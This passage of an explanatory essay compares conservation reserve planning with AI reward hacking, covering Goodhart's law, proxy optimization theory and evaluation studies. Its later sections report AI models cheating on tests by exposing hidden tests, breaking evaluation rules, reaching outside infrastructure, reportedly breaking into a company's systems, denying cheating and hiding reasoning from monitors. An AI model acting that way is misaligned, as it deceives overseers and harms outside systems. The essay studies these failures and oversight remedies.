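Matching can also test whether a map of priorities influenced where governments created reserves. Tjaden-McClement, Naidoo and colleagues (2025), in *Global prioritization schemes vary in their impact*, examined two maps. Biodiversity Hotspots marks regions that have many plants found nowhere else and have lost over 70% of their habitat. Last of the Wild marks the largest areas with little human disturbance. The researchers divided the world's land into squares 5 km wide and paired squares inside each map's priority areas with similar squares outside them, in the same country and type of habitat. They then compared how protection grew in both groups before and after each map came out.

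The hotspot map had no detectable effect on protection. Protection of the matched hotspot squares rose from 5.3% in 1980 to 12.1% in 2021, but protection of the comparison squares rose about as much, from 4.4% to 11.3%. Protection jumped in the hotspots after 2000, when the map came out, but it jumped by almost exactly the same amount in the comparison squares. In the Last of the Wild areas, by contrast, protection grew faster than in the comparison group by 0.14 percentage points a year. Over 19 years this added about 322,000 km² of protected land, or 2.7% of the land in the sample.

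Tjaden-McClement and colleagues suggest that governments followed the second map because it pointed to remote land, which they already tended to protect. If so, the map that had an effect was the one that required the least change. The hotspot result, though, leaves out 86% of the hotspot squares because they had no good match. Madagascar, for example, lies entirely within a hotspot, so it has no squares outside it for comparison.

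Those maps were general advice to the whole world, but even many plans for particular regions led to nothing. *Knowing but not doing*, a 2008 review by Andrew Knight and colleagues, surveyed researchers who had published conservation assessments. It found that two-thirds of the assessments had produced no conservation action, mainly because most of the researchers had never planned for any.

A later survey, *The use, and usefulness, of spatial conservation prioritizations* (Sinclair et al., 2018), found that 58% of the plans in its sample were meant for use, and respondents said that 74% of those had led to action. If none of the other plans led to action, the share for the whole sample is about 43%, not far above Knight's one-third. Both surveys relied on reports from people involved in the work, and those whose plans succeeded may have been more willing to reply.

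### What the evidence says about optimization

McIntosh and colleagues searched for studies of what systematic plans had achieved after the plans were finished. They screened about 10,000 articles and found 43 that reported outcomes, but only three studies had a rigorous enough design, and none of the three measured outcomes for nature. They stress that this is a null result, so it does not mean that the plans failed. Their search may also have missed a few studies. They learned of one of the three from an expert because their search terms had not found it, and a broader search returned 342 more articles that they did not screen.

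One of the three studies examined land bought by The Nature Conservancy across the United States. In every state, the purchases tended to fall in the charity's priority areas, but the pattern was the same before and after it drew up its formal plans, which may be because its staff already knew which places mattered. In another study, on the island of Réunion, local participants rejected the planning software Marxan because they disagreed with its assumptions, such as giving features of biodiversity a value.

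To say that optimization worked is to claim that a plan changed what people did, that their actions reduced losses, and that the optimizer's sites did better than the ones planners would otherwise have chosen. Good evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others. For example, The Nature Conservancy's purchases were in the right places, but this is not evidence that the formal plans guided those purchases.

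The best later evidence comes from South Africa. *Practical actions for applied systematic conservation planning*, by Botts, Pence and colleagues, describes the country as a world leader in putting such plans to use. Planners there map "Critical Biodiversity Areas", land outside reserves that the country needs to meet its conservation targets. Officials consult the maps when deciding whether to allow a change in land use. According to the South African National Biodiversity Institute (SANBI), reserves and these areas together usually make up about 30% of a map.

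von Staden, Lötter and colleagues (2022), in *An evaluation of the effectiveness of Critical Biodiversity Areas*, used matching to test the maps in Mpumalanga province. People cleared 54–72% less land in the critical areas than in comparable natural areas, which saved about 6,300 hectares. Reserves in the province had a stronger effect, with 88% less clearing, but they faced less pressure to begin with.

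This is good evidence that a systematic plan can reduce clearing when officials have to consider it. Some of the clearing may have moved to other natural land, so the true reduction may be smaller than it appears. This could still help wildlife, since the maps are meant to steer development away from the places that are hardest to replace. But a map drawn by experts without software might have reduced clearing just as much if officials had given it the same weight. The evidence that optimized choices are better than others still comes almost entirely from simulations and comparisons of mapped coverage, like those in earlier sections.

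An agency could test this directly at little extra cost. Before running the optimizer, the agency's staff would list the sites they would buy without it. The agency would then survey every site that only the staff or only the optimizer had chosen. If the agency bought the optimizer's sites, later clearing on the staff's unbought sites would indicate how much loss the staff's choice could have prevented. Clearing on similar unprotected land would indicate how much loss buying the optimizer's sites had prevented.

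## Applying the lessons to capable AI systems

Every check in the last section relies on the program stopping after it proposes a plan. Developers now build AI agents, which carry out an instruction over many steps by writing code, searching the web and operating other software. They train many of these agents by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind CAPTAIN, so an agent's behaviour, like a reserve plan, depends partly on a written objective. *Reward hacking* means scoring highly on that objective in ways its designers did not want.

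### Why more optimization can make a proxy worse

Optimizing a proxy that leaves something out may still do good for a while. Suppose managers can use 100 km² of land for birds or for insects. They currently manage 20 km² for birds and 60 km² for insects, and leave 20 km² unused. The true value is the product of the two areas, so it is low if either group gets very little land. The objective counts only the area managed for birds, and insects always keep at least 1 km².

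| How far the optimizer goes | Birds | Insects | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 60 | 1,200 |
| Uses the spare land | 40 | 60 | 2,400 |
| Takes a little from insects | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Takes most of it | 80 | 20 | 1,600 |
| Takes all it can | 99 | 1 | 99 |

Given the same objective and data, a weak optimizer, which stops at 50, more than doubles the true value, while a strong one destroys over 90% of it.

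*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that this happens under fairly general conditions. In its model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that includes only *J* of them. More of any attribute is better, but every attribute uses some of a limited supply of resources. Each attribute also has a minimum below which it can't fall. The robot keeps changing the world until its objective is as high as it can go.

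Their first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its minimum. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the objective includes. This would increase the objective, so the state could not have been final.

This need not be a disaster, because the minimum might be tolerable. The second result identifies when it is not. Choose any level of utility, however low. The robot will end below that level if two conditions hold:

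- Pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than the chosen level. Diminishing returns and rising costs tend to produce this.
- At least one missing attribute has a low enough minimum.

The second condition explains why a floor helps. If the law reserved 30 km² for insects, the strong optimizer would stop at 70 km² for birds, and the true value would be 2,100, still well above its starting value.

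The most questionable assumption is that all attributes compete for the same resources. Real species share habitat, so a forest bought for its birds also protects beetles. Without this overlap, surrogates would be useless. The theorem also describes where optimization ends but not when it becomes harmful, so it gives no reason to think that a particular system has already passed that point.

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer is to make the robot leave unchanged every attribute that its objective omits. In the example, insects keep their 60 km², birds get the spare 20 km², and the true value reaches 2,400. Any gain in the objective is then a real gain, but somebody has to list what the robot must leave alone, and that list may be long and partly unknown.

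The other remedy is regular revision. At fixed intervals the person looks at the world and keeps the objective, replaces it or switches the robot off. Revision alone guarantees nothing, because a robot could ruin an attribute missing from the objective for a tiny gain before the first inspection. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the robot lowers a missing attribute only as far as its gains require. The person can then make steady progress by including in the objective whichever attributes currently add the most value for the resources they use. At the start of the example, another square kilometre adds about 60 to the true value if it goes to birds and 20 if it goes to insects, so the objective should count birds. Once each has 50 km², the two gains are equal and the person should stop the robot. This method works only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with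 how often the person inspects it, and does not interfere with the inspections.

Planners who rerun their optimizer after each round of purchases use a version of this remedy if they reconsider the objective as well as the data.

### Four ways a measure can break

A proxy can fail in ways other than leaving something out. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which optimization destroys the relationship between a measure and a goal, and each has a counterpart in conservation.

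| Variant | What breaks the relationship | Conservation example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest scores also chooses the luckiest errors | The optimizer's curse in estimates of site value |
| Extremal | The search reaches conditions where the usual relationship no longer holds | Minimum sets that rely on populations at the edge of their range |
| Causal | Somebody raises the measure by a route that does not affect the goal | Reserves on land that nobody would have cleared |
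| Adversarial | Others with different goals respond to the measure | Anglers who cross-hatched the whole reef map |

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest kind to beat, since Bayesian methods like Smith and Winkler's correct for it. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because data from ordinary conditions may show no sign of it.

The errors in a measure determine whether selecting harder for high scores merely disappoints or does real damage. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the true goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, Goodhart's law is weak, meaning that selecting for higher scores brings less true value than the scores suggest. But if enormous errors are rare yet more common than enormous true values, higher scores go with lower true values among the top options. Suppose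 one map record in 10,000 has a typing error that multiplies a site's value by a thousand. A planner comparing 100 sites will probably not encounter one, but an optimizer searching a million sites will find about a hundred and rank them first.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows the extremal kind in AI systems. It defines a proxy as a measure that correlates with the true goal under ordinary behaviour (the *base policy*). Reward hacking occurs when a system optimized for the proxy does worse on the true goal than ordinary behaviour does. In one of the paper's simulations, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers, and the true goal is short journeys. Average speed is a reasonable proxy, since human drivers' journeys are shorter when traffic moves faster. But the self-driving cars trained to maximize average speed blocked a motorway on-ramp, which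 kept traffic on the motorway flowing freely and left the drivers on the ramp waiting indefinitely.

Their remedy subtracts a penalty from the proxy score for entering situations, or taking actions, that are rare under ordinary behaviour. The weight on the penalty is in essence

λ = σ√(1 − r²),

where r is the correlation between proxy and goal under ordinary behaviour, and σ is the spread of the proxy scores. A better proxy needs less restraint: λ is 0.8σ if r is 0.6, but 0.6σ if r is 0.8. The table gives losses on the true goal in three of the simulations, so lower is better. The units differ between rows.

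| Simulation | Ordinary behaviour | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 2.28 | 57.38 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | 12.26 | 29.57 | 11.17 | 2.65 |
| Insulin doses | 72.6 | 599.0 | 47.6 | 43.4 |

The penalty prevented the disaster in every case. It also achieved about 85% of the possible improvement over ordinary behaviour in the traffic and insulin simulations, but only 11% in the pandemic simulation. Laidlaw and co-authors picked the penalty weight that gave the best result on the true goal, which a designer who can't measure that goal could not do.

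Keeping an optimizer close to ordinary behaviour is safe only if that behaviour is acceptable. Governments ordinarily put conservation reserves on land that nobody wants, and an optimizer held close to past practice would continue to do so.

### How current AI systems exploit their tests

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) described its experiments as unlikely to capture the adversarial variant, because the language models in them were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. It warned that later systems might be able to do this, and current systems can.

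METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR was trying to estimate the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement.

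The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models simulated computer systems to break into, with rules about what they may attack. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model examined sometimes broke the rules. When a setup error made one task impossible, the model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own infrastructure, which set off a security alert. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a successful attack in July 2026, in which OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on tests OpenAI had set them.

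Telling a model not to cheat may not stop it. Rogero reproduces a METR experiment from 2025 in which a model hacked its task in 80% of attempts. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%. When asked to use only the methods the task's designer intended, the model hacked the task in 95% of attempts.

Other tests give much lower figures. *OWE-Bench* (2026) ran fourteen models on long engineering tasks and found attempts to exploit the grading in 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3%). Tampering with the grader never raised a score, because the grader used its own clean copy of the code. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found rates from zero, for two Claude models, to 13.9%. By contrast, *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that nearly every model tried to recover answers to coding problems instead of working them out, mostly on the hardest problems.

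The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against combining such rates, because they depend on the task, the instructions and what the model can access. For the same reason, nobody can yet say that more capable models cheat more often. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, gave models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and found that stronger models generally cheated more. AISI found no clear trend, and Rogero cites another benchmark in which more capable models did less reward hacking overall. These mixed results don't contradict Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, because it concerns a single objective pursued further and further, while two commercial models differ in their training as well as their ability. More capable models do seem to cheat in more sophisticated ways.

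*SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses a check that conservation planners would recognise. It gives the agent one set of tests and withholds another that combines the same features as a real user would. A solution that properly implements the features should pass both sets, so the difference between the two pass rates measures how much the agent has tailored its code to the visible tests. This gap grew by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the program.

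Developers can make the same mistake when they train a model to behave well. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a fictional dilemma gives an AI agent a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Training on examples that also explained the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and using more of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

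Training on cases like the test did not, however, reduce bad behaviour in separate automated audits. A team that looked only at the test would have thought the problem was almost solved. A planner who checks a plan against the species used to make it can be misled in the same way. Kutasov and colleagues got better results by training on conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice. With less than a twentieth as much of this material, the model improved about as much on the test and also did better on the audits. These are one company's experiments on its own older models, but they support teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour over training it on cases like the test.

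### Who defines the agent's world

Some researchers have studied the use of reinforcement learning in environmental management, and their main concern is who defines the problem. *Power and accountability in reinforcement learning applications to environmental policy* (Chapman, Scoville and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that sets fishing quotas. In a simple version, the agent observes the population of one fish species, chooses a quota each year, and earns a reward equal to the catch. This version omits the seabirds that eat the fish, so the agent has no reason to leave any for them. The best policy changes if the designer adds the rest of the food web or lets the agent close areas instead of setting quotas.

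Chapman and colleagues identify three kinds of power in these choices. Whoever writes the reward favours some interests over others, and whoever decides which rewards are worth considering sets the agenda. Most subtly, whoever describes the fishery as a single stock with an annual quota may lead everyone else to accept that description without question. A technology company that supplies the system will have settled much of each decision beforehand, even if a minister still signs it.

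Blame also becomes harder to assign. If the fish stock collapses, the developer can argue that nobody could have foreseen the result because the software learned its policy from experience. Chapman and colleagues recommend involving affected communities in defining the problem, keeping data and software open, and clarifying legal responsibility. In 2022 such systems were mostly proposals, so these arguments concern likely effects, not observed ones.

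*Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions* (Chapman, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compares reinforcement learning with *adaptive management*, in which managers treat each decision as a chance to learn and adjust the next one. It describes nearly a decade of adaptive management on the Tallapoosa River, where a dam affects many species. Managers monitored the wildlife and what people wanted from the river, so they could revise their aims as well as their forecasts. But they had to reduce the river to three conditions and four patterns of water release for the mathematics, and people still disagree about which pattern is best.

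An agent trained in simulation can handle far more conditions and options, but it can also learn quirks of the simulator, such as the length of each run, and then fail in a real river. Managers usually avoid experimenting when mistakes would be serious. An agent that keeps learning while it makes real decisions may be following a different policy a year after approval, and Chapman and colleagues ask how anyone can oversee such an agent.

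### Where the analogy fails

A reserve solver chooses from a fixed list of planning units. It can't edit the species map, persuade a farmer to sell or change the definition of a reserve. An agent with access to a computer may be able to do all three. This makes the lesson about omitted effects more important, because nobody can list every route to a high score. The lesson about hard constraints needs changing. When a planner locks a site out, no plan can include it, but an agent might break a rule written into its instructions. To get the same certainty, the conservation agency has to withhold the means to break the rule, for example by not giving the agent a password to the land register. AISI's infrastructure stayed safe because its engineers had built it securely, and *OWE-Bench* protected its scores with a separate copy of the code.

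Solvers also only produce a map, and people decide whether to act on it. Several bad plans in earlier sections did little harm because fishers, residents or officials rejected them first. An agent that can sign contracts may remove the time people have to object, which makes buying in stages and keeping the power to stop much more important. But an agent could also correct some of the bad data that spoil reserve plans, for example by comparing a forest map with recent photographs and finding the pine plantation before anyone buys it.

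Testing is the conservation practice that changes most when applied to capable AI systems. Marxan works the same way in a trial run as in a real one, so a planner can learn a lot by changing an input and running it again. METR, however, observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. If a model can recognise a test, good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. Asking the model is no substitute, because AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. The cheating was often missing from their written reasoning too. Rogero adds that a model trained to satisfy a monitor that reads its reasoning can learn to hide the reasoning and keep cheating. The conservation rule that a check stops being independent once it enters the objective applies even more strongly here.

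Designers may need to spell out less for a language model than for a solver. A solver has no information about what a planner meant, so it treats anything missing from the formula as unimportant. A language model has read a great deal about conservation, and if someone asks it to protect 30% of a country, it can point out that protecting only deserts would not conserve the country's frogs. But AISI also saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then take it. In this respect, an agent is more like the governments that read Target 11's quality clauses but pursued the percentage than like CAPTAIN, whose reward included only what it pursued.

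AI developers can set a model the same task thousands of times and know the right answer, whereas a conservation planner waits decades to learn whether a reserve worked. Most of the evidence on reward hacking comes from tasks with known answers, in coding and computer security. It shows what models can do when there is a grader to attack, but it is an uncertain guide to how often an agent would cheat when buying land for reserves.

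### Rewriting one instruction

Suppose a country covers 100,000 km² and protects 18% of it. A ministry tells an agent to "bring protected land to 30% at least cost", so the agent must add 12,000 km². It can search land records, negotiate with owners and draft legal orders. Five packages of land would reach the total, and the ministry could afford up to $500 million.

| Package | Cost | Habitat loss avoided inside | Threatened species with enough habitat, of 50 | Clearing moved elsewhere | Residents consent |
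|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | $50m | 100 km² | 20 | 0 | Yes |
| Frontier forest | $400m | 2,400 km² | 35 | 1,300 km² | Yes |
| Forest and wetland | $450m | 2,000 km² | 50 | 1,200 km² | No |
| Forest and wetland, with help for farmers | $480m | 1,700 km² | 50 | 300 km² | No |
| The same, with a different valley | $495m | 1,600 km² | 50 | 300 km² | Yes |

An agent that follows the instruction as written will choose the desert. A capable agent might find an even cheaper option, such as counting overlapping reserves twice or relabelling army training grounds as protected.

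The ministry should first state the goal, "so that the country's native species survive". Then the agent and the officials who check its work will know that relabelling land doesn't achieve it, and they won't mistake the percentage for the goal. But this statement can't be used to rank two packages, and almost anyone can claim their plan serves it.

The ministry then changes the measure. It makes 30% a minimum, replaces "least cost" with a limit of $500 million, and asks the agent to prevent as much habitat loss as possible within that limit. The agent now chooses the frontier forest instead of the desert, which avoids creating a residual reserve. The result now depends on a forecast of how much land will be cleared, which a separate team should make so that the agent can't inflate it.

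Choosing the frontier forest leaves 15 threatened species without enough habitat. Setting a habitat floor for each of the 50 species rules out that choice and selects the forest and wetland package, so the agent can no longer sacrifice a few species for a better total. Species that nobody has mapped still have no floor. The ministry should add that if no package meets every floor, the agent must report this and not lower a floor itself.

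So far the agent has counted only what happens inside the reserves. Once the ministry subtracts the clearing that moves elsewhere, the forest and wetland package saves 800 km² instead of 2,000. The package that also helps farmers raise their yields saves 1,400 km², so it now ranks first. For effects nobody has thought of, the ministry can use Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy and require the agent to ask before doing anything outside a short list of permitted actions. This guards against unexpected methods, though permitted actions can still have unexpected results.

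Residents of one valley in that package refuse to give up their grazing land. The ministry makes consent a condition, not a penalty in the score, so the agent has to replace the valley with another. The net saving falls by 100 km² to 1,300 km², and the cost rises by $15 million. But an agent that needs a "yes" may find that pressure or misleading promises are the quickest way to get one. People the residents trust, not the agent, should therefore explain the offer and record the answer. They may still fail to consult herders who are away for the season.

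The ministry then keeps some evidence out of the agent's reach: survey records for a group of species, satellite images, and a set of similar unprotected sites for comparison. An independent team uses this evidence to judge the agent's work. If the agent's own figures look much better than the held-out ones, the agent has probably fitted its plan to the data it could see, or altered the records. The team needs fresh evidence for each round, in case the agent or its developers have adjusted to the old results.

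Finally, the instruction needs an end and a way to change it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI system's objective to a contract that can't cover every event, and note that people often handle this by planning to renegotiate. The ministry could have the agent buy land in five rounds of 2,400 km², with a named official signing each purchase. After each round, officials would review both the objective and the data. They would stop the purchases if, for example, the clearing displaced to other land exceeded a third of the loss avoided, when the forecast was less than a fifth. The agent should have no control over whether the purchases stop and gain nothing by finishing them. This limits the damage one mistake can do and makes somebody responsible for it. The reviews won't catch a species' decline if it is too slow to show up within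 five rounds, and the signatures provide no check if officials sign everything put in front of them.

The final package costs almost ten times as much as the desert. With a better-worded instruction, the ministry can see what the extra $445 million would buy, but it may still decide not to spend the money. A government that wants only the headline figure can still give the agent the original instruction.
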